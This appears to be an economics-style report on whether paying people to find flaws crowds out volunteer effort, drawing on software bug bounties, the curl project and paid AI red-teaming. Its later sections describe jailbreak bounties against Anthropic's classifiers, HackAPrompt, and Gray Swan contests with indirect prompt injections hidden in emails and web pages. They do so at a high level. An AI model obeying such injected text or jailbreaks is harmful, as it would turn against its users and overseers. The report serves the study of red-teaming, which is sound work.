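The comparison between open-source programmers and AI testers is weakest for inventing something new. Starting a software project usually commits a programmer to months of upkeep, so a busy sponsored programmer has good reason to put it off, whereas a new jailbreak may take only an afternoon. Bounties for security bugs also pay for a particular result, unlike sponsorships, so a bounty for new attacks could lead testers to invent more of them while it stayed open.

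A developer that paid a well-known hobbyist could easily overlook a decline in teaching, because it would see the reports that came in but not the questions that went unanswered on a Discord server. If newcomers learn mainly from a few experts, the loss might show only a year or two later, when fewer newcomers had become skilled enough to find anything. Open source is also no guide to how much worse the loss would be under a secrecy agreement, because sponsored programmers and company employees on projects such as Rust still publish their code.

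Paying hobbyists to check one another's reports still looks fairly safe. But if they behave like the programmers on Stack Overflow, they will do some of that checking in time they now spend helping others.

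## How bug hunters respond to bounties in ordinary software

The search for security bugs in ordinary software is the closest precedent for paid AI testing. Bug hunters examine a company's product from outside and report what they find to the company. Netscape began paying bounties for such reports in 1995, and Mozilla has done so for its Firefox browser since 2004. But in 2009 many hunters were still reporting bugs for free, and some had begun to resent it.

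### The campaign against free bugs

That March, an interviewer asked the security researcher Charlie Miller whether he had thought of reporting a bug in Apple's Safari browser to the company. "I never give up free bugs," Miller replied, as quoted in SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)*. He said that bugs had a market value and that Apple paid its own staff to find them. The campaign that followed was called No More Free Bugs.

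Miller argued on a security mailing list in April that companies would never appreciate or reward researchers' effort as long as researchers gave them bugs for nothing. On this view, free work was keeping payment away, the reverse of the usual worry about crowding out. A company that receives good reports for nothing has little reason to budget for them, so every volunteer makes it harder for others to earn a living from the same skill.

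Miller (2009) wondered what would happen if nobody reported a bug for a year, and suggested that the big software companies pay into a fund for independent finders, perhaps held at CERT, which coordinates responses to security flaws. The fund resembles the arrangement that did best in Kannan and Telang's model, but with money from the companies instead of the public. Miller also expected payment to increase the total amount of bug hunting, because more people would look for bugs in Internet Explorer for cash than for their name in an advisory. Miller would have been happy for researchers to get any money at all, but Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments suggest that a small payment can motivate people less than no payment.

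Other researchers on the list were unconvinced. Joanna Rutkowska saw no reason why companies would start paying, or even care, unless many of the strikers turned to crime. Sebastian Krahmer, of the Linux company SUSE, doubted that the work was so hard. He had thrown away bugs like those in many published advisories because they seemed too trivial to interest anyone. According to SensePost, Ross Thomas of the security firm Sophos complained that Miller was being cavalier with the safety of other people's data.

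Thomas had a point, since such a strike leaves users exposed while the two sides bargain. The campaign shows that some unpaid hunters will withhold bugs for a better price. It is weak evidence of how hunters without rare bugs would behave, and nobody seems to have counted how many hunters stopped reporting.

### How closely reports follow the money

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of bounties at Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Chrome spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties, averaging about $1,160 each. Firefox spent about $570,000 on 190, or $3,000 each. Chrome usually paid little but offered the chance of a large sum, while Firefox paid a fixed amount.

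Chrome therefore got far more paid reports for the same money. Its lottery-like rewards may have helped, but the browsers also differed in design, and Firefox had many more critical bugs. Bounties accounted for only about a quarter of the security bugs that the companies announced and fixed (28 per cent at Chrome and 24 per cent at Firefox). Finifter and colleagues judged that the cost of both programmes compared well with that of hiring full-time researchers.

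Firefox's later figures suggest that the number of reports can rise without better pay. Between 2017 and 2019, Mozilla paid $965,750 for 348 bugs. It paid for nearly twice as many bugs a year as in the earlier period, at a slightly lower average of $2,775 per bug.

Economists measure the effect of pay on bug reports as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in pay. An elasticity of 1 means that 10 per cent more money brings 10 per cent more reports. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated this elasticity from the records of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms and employed one of the two researchers. They used over 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports, and allowed for factors such as each programme's age and each firm's industry, revenue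 and fame.

The estimated elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a typical programme that doubled its bounties would get 7 to 15 per cent more valid reports. The median programme received four a month, so it would get about half a report more a month.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money. If that carried over to AI testers, it would support P1, the premise that volunteers act mainly from intrinsic or social motives. But higher bounties might also bring in few extra reports because there aren't many bugs left to find. If outsiders could discover only five bugs in a website this month, a higher bounty couldn't raise that number. Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of how serious the bugs were. Serious bugs are rarer and pay better, so high bounties tend to go with few reports, and the researchers admit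 that this probably led them to underestimate the effect of money.

In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for bugs in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least important ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google, analysed 957 bugs that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024. The programme received about 13 more bugs a month after the change, a rise of 37 per cent. That rise may have had other causes, because the researchers could not find a clear jump in the total when rewards went up.

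The effect was clearer for the most valuable work. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. That gives an elasticity of 1.3, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.4. For bugs in the most important systems, the estimate was 7.2, with an even wider range. For all bugs of high or critical severity, it was only 0.24, close to Sridhar and Ng's figure. There was no significant change in any of these categories in two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

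The two studies are compatible if most hunters barely respond to price and a few skilled ones respond strongly. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners want exposure and hardly look at the bounty, while the best hunters can choose where to work. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish "professional" hunters, who depend on the income, from "incidental" ones, who come across a bug while using a product. They think incidental hunters, who are the majority, need enough money to make a report worth writing, and that paying more than that changes little. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after the pay rise.

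Google's was the only large programme to raise its rewards in that period, so a professional could earn more by switching to it. If every company had tripled its top reward at once, Google's programme would have attracted fewer people from the others, and the elasticity would probably have been lower.

Tripling the top reward did not visibly drive away the incidental hunters, which is some evidence against P2, the premise that payment weakens people's motives or draws them from unpaid work. But Google had paid for bugs for over a decade, so these hunters were already used to rewards. As with the German volunteers whose allowance went up, we cannot tell from a rise in pay what happened when payment began.

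Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because hunters began to use AI tools widely in 2025. Elasticity could be higher now, since a hunter attracted by a bounty can buy more computing power and search more without spending more time. Reviewers also face more worthless AI-written reports, a problem that led the curl project to end its bounty. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now requires a simple, reproducible test case for any reward. Professionals will supply one, but an incidental hunter who has just seen Firefox crash may decide that the bounty is no longer worth the trouble.

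### When a new programme opens

Bounty programmes also compete with one another for hunters. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most received a burst of reports in the first weeks, followed by a long decline. On average, the rate of discovery fell by about 60 per cent with each tenfold increase in a programme's age.

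Individual hunters also run out of ideas. Once they have found the bugs that their particular skills reveal, they do better to try those skills on a different company's software. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the expected payoff from pursuing further bugs falls if a hunter stays with one programme, even though later bugs pay more, but can keep rising slightly if the hunter moves between programmes.

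Maillart and colleagues then used 1,212 monthly observations to test whether new programmes drew reports away from existing ones. In their simplest model, each new launch was associated with 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. When they let the effect vary with the existing programme's age, the loss started at between 1.2 and 2.3 reports for a brand-new programme and, by their estimates, disappeared after about 16 to 22 months, perhaps because the hunters who chase novelty have left by then.

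Sridhar and Ng dispute this result. They point out that companies may open programmes because existing ones are doing well, which would distort the comparison. To avoid this, they used the number of data breaches reported in the previous nine months, which might persuade a company's board to start a bounty but should not otherwise affect the number of bugs that hunters report. They found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on existing ones.

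Their objection is weaker than it looks, because if companies open programmes when reports are plentiful, launches and reports will tend to rise together, which would hide displacement rather than falsely suggest it. Their estimate was also negative, at 0.07 fewer reports for each launch, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.09. These small losses could add up, since they counted every launch on HackerOne, including private programmes open only to invited hunters. If 20 programmes opened in a month, the median programme would lose about a third of its four reports.

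Some displacement seems likely because hunters have reasons to move between programmes, but neither study establishes how much, and both covered only programmes that paid. Bounties could attract volunteers more strongly than they attract hunters from other bounties, because volunteers have no bounty income to give up. The attraction could also be weaker if volunteers care less about money than hunters do.

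### What hunters say they want

Few bug bounty hunters say they want only money. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) first asked 56 hunters to list whatever influenced their work. They then asked 159 hunters to rate the items and interviewed 24. From the ratings, they calculated a score for each benefit. The chance that a hunter ranks one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of both scores. Money scored 0.191 and enjoyment 0.140, so the chance that a hunter ranks money above enjoyment is 58 per cent (0.191 / 0.331).

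| Benefit | Score | Chance that a hunter ranks money above it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career prospects | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Helping to secure the internet | 0.062 | 75% |

Bug hunters rank money as their top motive, only just ahead of learning. Altruism ranks well below both, and reputation lower still, which surprised the researchers. By contrast, many of the first AI testers told Inie and colleagues that they valued credit and worried about harm. Bounties may have attracted a different sort of person, or the hunters may have taken "reputation" to mean points on a bounty website rather than the respect of their peers.

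Hunters who earn money still enjoy the work and still share what they know. Of the 24 people interviewed, 22 described hunters exchanging information, and 18 learned from bug reports that others had published, even though only the first person to report a bug gets paid. This is some evidence against the fear that bounties would stop AI testers from sharing ideas, although it depends on companies letting hunters publish. Publishing also has a drawback for hunters, who described people copying a newly published attack and racing to try it on other companies.

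Slow or missing replies scored highest among the difficulties hunters described, followed by disappointing responses, such as a company deciding that a bug was less serious than the hunter thought and paying less for it. Boredom scored less than half as much as slow replies. Akgul and colleagues originally asked separately why people left programmes, but combined those answers with the general complaints because the two overlapped so much. The results are therefore only an indirect guide to why people quit.

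Even so, payment helps to create the second complaint. A volunteer might be annoyed if a company underrated a report, but a hunter who expected $1,000 and received $100 is $900 short. Hunters could leave over this while still interested in finding bugs, and a company could bring some of them back by explaining its decisions.

Like most studies of paid contributors, the survey leaves out people who stopped contributing when payment was introduced. Akgul and colleagues recruited people who were active in bounties, many of them through recent public reports, so their sample would not include anyone who followed the example of Debian's protesters and withdrew in disgust.

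### Unpaid programmes beside paid ones

If payment destroyed the willingness to report bugs for free, official programmes that offer only thanks should have stopped receiving reports by now. The largest well-documented one is at the US Department of Defense, whose Cyber Crime Center (DC3) has accepted reports from the public since November 2016. The department started this unpaid programme after the success of Hack the Pentagon, an event that paid hunters.

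DC3's vulnerability disclosure programme pays finders no cash. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the rewards as public recognition, titles such as report of the month, and, for one annual winner, a bag of gifts that included a sweatshirt. Yet DC3's *VDP BugBytes Apr 2026* (2026) lists 59,698 reported vulnerabilities and 5,749 researchers since the launch, up from 58,981 and 5,607 in *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026). So 142 researchers joined in those two months, nearly ten years after the programme began, and paid bounties had not stopped newcomers from reporting for free.

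The yearly numbers have fallen, however. The trade publication SC Media gives 7,349 reports for 2022 and about 5,000 for 2023, and DC3's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows about 4,500 for 2025. Competition from bounties could be one reason. The end of the pandemic could be another, since reports had risen well above their earlier level during it.

Ageing could explain the rest of the decline. Reports to the unpaid programme fell by about 10 per cent between 2023 and 2025, about as much as they would have if the programme had followed the average decline that Maillart and colleagues found in paid ones. The match may be luck, since their average comes from 35 commercial programmes in their first few years. But the recent decline is no larger than expected for a paid programme of the same age, so it is poor evidence that bounties are drawing volunteers away from the Pentagon's programme.

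Civilian agencies have a similar arrangement, a shared platform for unpaid reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened in 2021. The Record reports that the platform handled 7,058 submissions for 51 agencies in 2023, with numbers well up on the year before. Part of the increase must be due to the 11 agencies whose programmes joined that year. The platform can also host paid events, and SC Media mentions one, Hack DHS, for the Department of Homeland Security.

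These totals overstate the amount of useful work. Only 1,094 (about 15 per cent) of CISA's submissions in 2023 were valid, and DC3 has found something to act on in roughly 54 per cent of the reports it has received since 2016. Neither agency's totals show whether the same people kept submitting reports. If experienced hunters left for bounties and beginners took their places, the number of reports could stay the same while their quality fell.

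Unpaid programmes do offer hunters legal permission to report bugs. In a HackerOne survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of 1,698 leading hunters had kept a bug to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Akgul and colleagues found that hunters valued legal protection more than career prospects. A bounty usually brings both money and permission, so some of the reports that companies credit to the money might have come anyway once hunters knew that nobody would sue them. An AI developer could test this cheaply by first opening an unpaid programme with a clear safe harbour and adding bounties later.

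### A gift or an apprenticeship

Some people report bugs for free because they want to help. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues, "I just want to make companies secure," and reported bugs whether or not there was a reward. Another looked for programmes that paid nothing because their bugs were easier to find, and mostly wanted practice and a high bug count.

Unpaid reporting can be training for beginners. They face less competition, learn how to write a report, and collect evidence of their skill. HackerOne's chief executive told Sridhar and Ng that it takes at least two or three years to earn a high reputation. A record of valid reports can also help researchers get invited to private programmes, which made up most of HackerOne's programmes when the company last published figures. When DC3 names a researcher of the month, that person has something to show an employer.

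If many unpaid hunters are training for paid work, bounties could increase free reporting by creating that work. This crowding in would be unstable, because the most capable people would keep leaving for bounties or jobs, and the supply of beginners would shrink if the paid work disappeared. An unpaid programme for AI flaws might then receive plenty of reports but lose each skilled tester after a year or two.

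No study in this field has followed the same hunters from unpaid to paid work, so nobody knows how many are apprentices. The low score for reputation counts somewhat against the apprenticeship idea, while the high score for learning supports it. Maillart and colleagues warn companies against using bounties mainly to recruit staff, as they thought Uber was doing in 2016. Hunters who did not expect a job offer might lose interest, and a programme needs a large and changing crowd.

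### Many hunters, few earners

Most hunters earn very little. Finifter and colleagues found that the typical person rewarded by Chrome or Firefox received a single reward. Of the 115 people who reported their yearly bounty income in the survey by Akgul and colleagues, 33 earned less than $1,000, 57 earned between $1,000 and about $30,000, and only 12 earned $75,000 or more. Someone who hunts for five hours a week and makes $1,000 a year earns less than $4 an hour.

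Valid reports are concentrated in the same way. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure for HackerOne in which the top 7 per cent of hunters made nearly 40 per cent of them. If 100 hunters made 1,000 valid reports in a year, the top seven would make about 400, an average of 57 each, and the other 93 would average six or seven. Losing the top seven would remove about as many reports as losing 62 of the others. The top hunters' bugs are probably also more serious, which would make the loss greater.

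If AI testing also depends on a few people, counting the remaining volunteers would be a poor way to measure crowding out, because a developer could hire the seven best and leave the community almost as large as before. Bounties are less likely than full-time contracts to draw the best testers away from volunteering, since a hunter can collect one and return to unpaid work the next day. But the best hunters also respond most to higher pay, so a large enough bounty could take up most of their time.

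The many hunters who earn little are harder to classify as paid or volunteer. They are nominally paid, but they earn nothing for most of their hours, because a search may fail or someone else may report the bug first. Presumably they carry on because they enjoy it, are learning, or hope for a big win. An AI developer that opened a bounty could turn hundreds of hobbyists into hunters like these. Most would still earn almost nothing, but they would have to follow the developer's rules, which might include a ban on publishing.

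## What happened when the curl project stopped paying for reports

In Deci's puzzle experiment, the students who had earned money lost interest once the payments stopped. In 2026 the maintainers of curl, which is free software, unintentionally ran a rough version of the same test. They ended a bounty that had lasted almost seven years but kept accepting unpaid reports of security bugs. The number of reports fell for about a month, then rose to double the 2025 level. If payment had destroyed people's willingness to report bugs for free, the number should have stayed low.

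Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and manufacturers build it into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In *The pressure* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Stenberg has described each stage of the change on his blog and in a weekly email, *Daniel's week*. Nearly all the figures come from him, and he also helped make the decisions.

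### The bounty and its decline

The curl project began paying for reports through HackerOne in April 2019. By the time it stopped, it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and finders had received over $100,000, an average of at least $1,150 per vulnerability. That is close to the average Chrome bounty. Most of the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that large software companies pay into. According to The Stack, curl's own HackerOne page shows only $16,300 in payments.

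For years, a little over 15 per cent of submissions described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg mainly blamed "AI slop", reports that people had generated with a chatbot and not checked. But reports without obvious signs of AI had also got worse, and more people were trying to pass off whatever they had found as a critical vulnerability.

Reports of real vulnerabilities still came in at about one a month, so the junk had not visibly driven away the people who found them. Stenberg had counted 64 by January 2024 and, posting as bagder, 78 by April 2025, and the final count was 87. The share of reports that were real fell because the other reports multiplied. Submissions had averaged about seven a month up to January 2024, but were arriving at three or four a week by the time of Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

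Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the prospect of a reward had created "too strong incentives" to hunt for problems dishonestly and even invent them. Stenberg expected the best reporters to keep reporting without a bounty.

### Reports without rewards

When the project stopped paying for reports, it also moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub. Submissions fell, but Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of 12 February that the team had already confirmed one of the unpaid reports, about a mistake more than two decades old. Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again* that the team found GitHub's system badly suited to the job and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By 13 March, no reporter had questioned the lack of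 a reward.

Reports then came in faster, and in late April *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the recent rate at about double that of 2025, with 15 to 16 per cent confirmed. Another 43 per cent or so of the 2026 reports identified an ordinary bug, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). More than half were therefore useful, compared with about a third of those that curl had received by January 2024.

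| Period in 2026 | Where people sent reports | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GitHub | Fewer than before | At least one |
| March and April | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% of reports |
| May | HackerOne | More than one a day | 12 waiting for the next release |
| July | Closed | None accepted | None |
| First week of August | HackerOne | 7 | 1 |
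| Several days in October | HackerOne | About 10 a day | 13 waiting for the next release |
| Third week of November | Mostly GitHub | 8 | None |

The team closed the system in July to rest. It feared a backlog when the system reopened, but only seven reports arrived in the first week. The October surge led the team to require people to report all but the most serious flaws publicly on GitHub from 26 October, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. That has made the total harder to count. On 5 December Stenberg still described the total as quite large, with 19 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

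By 17 November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in the whole life of the bounty. A few probably came from reports sent before the bounty ended. But the team became stricter during the year about what counted as a vulnerability, so looser standards can't explain the increase. After years of paying for reports, curl still had people willing to send it valid ones for free. That is evidence against the strongest form of P2, though several other things changed at about the same time.

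### Better tools and a change of address

The most important change was in AI tools for finding bugs. They were already improving before the bounty ended. In December 2025, all three vulnerabilities then waiting for release had come from AI-powered tools. The tools improved much further in the spring. When somebody asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, again as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Stenberg writes in *"ignore the slop"* that by late October, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI.

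In April, people from more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they too were getting more reports of decent quality. Firefox still pays for bugs, so the increase did not depend on abolishing a bounty. Stenberg did not collect figures that would allow a proper comparison. If curl had kept its bounty, it might have received three times as many reports as in 2025, or no more than it actually did.

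AI could also hide a loss of motivation. Suppose a bug hunter used to get satisfaction worth 10 from a report that took effort worth 9. If years of payment reduced the satisfaction to 5, we would expect the hunter to quit when the money stopped. But if an AI tool had also cut the effort to 2, the hunter would carry on, and the loss would not show in the number of reports. Hours of work would be a better measure, but nobody outside curl's team can see how long a report took.

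February's fall in reports is hard to interpret because curl also changed platforms. Bounty hunters look for work and build up reputation scores on HackerOne, so leaving it could have reduced reports even if the bounty had stayed. Reports recovered after curl returned to HackerOne without a bounty, which suggests that the platform mattered, but the better tools arrived in the same weeks and could also explain the recovery. Sridhar and Ng found that valid reports respond only weakly to the size of a bounty, which is also consistent with the money having had a small effect, although they did not study what happens when a bounty falls to zero.

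### Other people's money

Some people who report bugs to curl without being paid by the project do so as part of their jobs. Engineers at Aisle, a security company with its own AI tools, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI and produced a list of 22 issues. An Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner reported the worst bug of the year.

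These companies have their own reasons to pay for the work. For a firm that sells bug-finding tools, finding flaws in a famous program that others have searched for decades is excellent advertising. When curl ended its bounty, other companies kept paying for the same search, so the case is weaker evidence about volunteers than the totals suggest. Aisle accounts for at most about two-fifths of the 81 vulnerabilities, since some of its 35 date from 2025, but other reporters may also have been working for employers.

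Reputation is another substitute. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in a public register of security flaws, and curl credits the finder. In 2022 Stenberg called a CVE in curl a "feather in the hat" for a researcher. In February 2026, with no money at stake, one person appealed to the register's operators because the curl team had refused to issue a CVE. Someone who wants a CVE for a job application may care little about also getting $1,000.

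The curl team seldom knows a reporter's age, experience or employer. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg explains that most have never sent curl anything before and that many use pseudonyms. This makes curl hard to compare with Deci's experiment, which tracked what paid and unpaid students did next. If curl's old bounty hunters all left in February and new people with better tools replaced them, the total number of reports could have risen even though payment had ruined the old hunters' interest.

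A researcher could check this fairly easily, because the project publishes most of its old reports. They could list the accounts that earned a bounty before February 2026 and count how many sent reports afterwards. Comparing these with accounts that had tried and failed to earn one would help separate the effect of the money from ordinary turnover.

### When reports exhaust the reviewers

The curl bounty also showed a fifth effect of payment, reviewer overload, in which payment attracts weak reports that use up the time of the volunteers who check them. This can happen even if the finders enjoy their work as much as ever, none of them has moved to a paid job or stopped in protest, and everyone can publish.

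In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was valid. With rewards averaging about $1,150, a submission earned less than $58 on average. That is good pay for ten minutes with a chatbot, though not for a day of careful reading. In July, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. A report that took a few minutes to produce could therefore take the team between 1.5 and 12 hours of combined work.

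Members of the team are not paid for that role, although Stenberg earns a living from companies that buy support for curl. Handling reports takes time away from other work on the project. In June 2026 Stenberg apologised to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes, and the next release had fewer new features than the team wanted.

Overload can also wear down reviewers' motivation. Stenberg complained in January that AI slop was "hampering our will to live". During the July break, the maintainers went back to reviewing features and polishing the website, and were reminded how much fun the work could be. They had not lost interest in this work, but security reports had left them little time for it. The reports resumed in August, and in October one member stepped down from the security team, though Stenberg does not connect this with the workload.

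It is unclear how much of this the bounty caused. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had no comparable surge in the year before curl stopped paying. Money alone therefore cannot explain the flood, though Stenberg suspected that it explained much of it. Unchecked AI reports also kept arriving on GitHub in February, after curl had stopped paying.

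The workload then grew even without a bounty, because good reports also take time to review. If three people spent half an hour each on every report, ten reports a day would take 15 hours of work. In November curl received a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's scanner. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four, one of which included a fix that would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg rated the reports highly but was already wondering whether curl should stay in the scheme if the findings remained so trivial. Ending a bounty can remove a reason to send junk, but it doesn't reduce the number of real bugs that cheap tools can find.

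People kept suggesting that the project charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected this because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real findings. Publishing minor reports seems to have helped more. Volunteers can now see the problems and offer to fix them, and by 21 November curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, a record. Stenberg attributes the influx partly to the public reports and partly to AI, which gives newcomers help and confidence. Volunteer effort on curl grew without payment because the work became easier to find and do.

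### Other programmes that cut back

The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's bounties, also paused new submissions in spring 2026. It had run since 2012 and awarded more than $1.5 million, with 80 per cent of payouts going to people who found bugs and 20 per cent to fixing them. Slashdot reports in *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* that HackerOne, which runs the programme, said AI was speeding up discovery and upsetting the balance between finding and fixing bugs. The concern was a shortage of people to make repairs, which can arise even if every report is valid.

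The pause ended the bounty at Node.js, a volunteer-run project for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Node.js had offered rewards through the fund since 2016 and had no budget to pay them itself. In its announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, Node.js asks researchers to keep reporting through HackerOne without pay.

Node.js could provide a better test than curl because it lost the money through someone else's decision, had no surge in reports the previous year, and stayed on the same platform. A researcher could compare its valid reports before and after the pause with those of similar projects that had never paid, to account for the general improvement in AI tools. The announcement contains no numbers, so it shows only that the project still wanted unpaid reports so far.

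Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Such a rule targets an easy way of producing junk reports and keeps the reward for everyone else. By October, it would have been useless to curl because it would have excluded every report the project received, including the valid ones.

### Overload in AI testing

AI developers can hire people to read reports, so a large number of weak submissions would mostly cost them money. Volunteers would also be affected if their reports waited in the same queue, since slow replies were the bug hunters' biggest complaint in the survey by Akgul and colleagues. Weak submissions would be a greater problem for a shared reporting system or a Discord community in which volunteers check one another's findings. If a developer paid for every jailbreak that such a community approved, the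 unpaid reviewers could soon have far more to read. Rerunning a jailbreak takes less time than tracing a fault through curl's code, but judging whether the model's answer is dangerous may require an expert.

People may also be more willing to do unpaid work for curl, a free program that almost everybody uses, than to save a rich AI company the cost of finding flaws itself. Miller objected to saving Apple that cost. Unpaid reports to curl are therefore only weak evidence that hobbyists would keep reporting to an AI developer that closed its bounty.

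A developer also could not tell whether volunteers were leaving by counting published jailbreaks. If hobbyists use AI to generate jailbreaks, a shrinking group could publish more each year.

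## Who has taken part in paid tests of AI models

Companies count the people who enter their paid programmes for testing AI models, but nobody has counted the people who test models for free. Several paid programmes have drawn a few hundred testers each, and one contest drew almost two thousand. These figures help show how many people money can attract and how little most of them earn, but are much less useful for judging what those people would have done without pay.

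### Anthropic's bounty and its public challenge

In 2024 Anthropic offered money to people who could get past new filters that screened what users typed and what the model answered. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that 800 people applied and that Anthropic invited 405, all but six of them through the application form. The company had one of its models grade the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before. They included hobbyists, academics and full-time bounty hunters.

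Only 183 people, fewer than half of those Anthropic had chosen, became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and having at least three of them blocked. To win the full $15,000, a tester needed one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, but Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

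Anthropic usually says the testing took over 3,000 hours, which is the bottom of the estimated range. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and a survey of participants to reach a central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours for each active tester over two months, at an average of $20 an hour. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, in which case the testers worked less and earned more per hour.

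In the next test, which ran for a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get a model with improved filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours each. A chart on the page gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the total may leave out people who did not pass it.

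Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's test in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed them all in the last two days. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000, including $25,000 to two who had not qualified for either advertised prize.

The challenge opened on 3 February with no prizes, and Anthropic added them on 5 February, so for two days people attacked the filters without any prize on offer. Anthropic could use its logs to check whether more people joined after the prizes were added, but it would have to allow for the usual burst of interest at a launch, which Maillart and colleagues found in software bounties. Even if the prizes increased turnout, the logs would not record what the newcomers had given up to take part.

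### Prize contests

HackAPrompt was an early contest to make a model print a set phrase. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) puts the prizes at $37,500, but the cash awards it lists add up to $16,500. Much of the rest was credit for sponsors' services. The winning team got $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in credits.

Gray Swan, a security company, now runs the best-known contests. AI developers and government institutes sponsor them, and they take place on a website called Arena. The first, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 and drew 631 people, who made 100,000 attempts to break 25 models, according to Gray Swan (2024). The next spring, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) counts 1.8 million attempts in that contest, about 62,000 of them successful.

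In late 2025 Gray Swan offered $40,000 again, this time for attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails and web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts.

The spring contest had 4.3 times as much prize money as either of the others. It drew 3.2 times as many people as the first and 4.3 times as many as the third, so turnout rose almost in proportion to the money. Sridhar and Ng found a far weaker response to money among bug hunters on HackerOne. But the contests also differed in length, difficulty and probably publicity, and three contests are too few to separate these causes.

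Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, as in software bounties. Gray Swan (2025) reported that by June 2025 it had paid out more than $370,000 and hired over ten contractors and several full-time staff directly from Arena's contestants. If these people used to post jailbreaks for free, the contests helped replace volunteer work with paid work. But Gray Swan also welcomes beginners with no technical background, so some recruits may never have tested a model before entering.

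The contests have since become almost continuous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the hidden-attack contest in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Someone who enjoys competing no longer has to go back to unpaid testing between contests.

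Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* reports that Arena has some 15,000 members, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* now gives a figure of more than 23,000. Most members probably compete rarely, since the spring 2025 contest drew only about 2,000 people. Gray Swan also invites members to attack models in their free time, in long-running challenges and weekly practice rounds. Prizes could crowd in this unpaid effort by giving people something to practise for. Little of the contest work is made public. Of the 8,648 successful attacks in the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan published 95 and shared the others with developers and government institutes.

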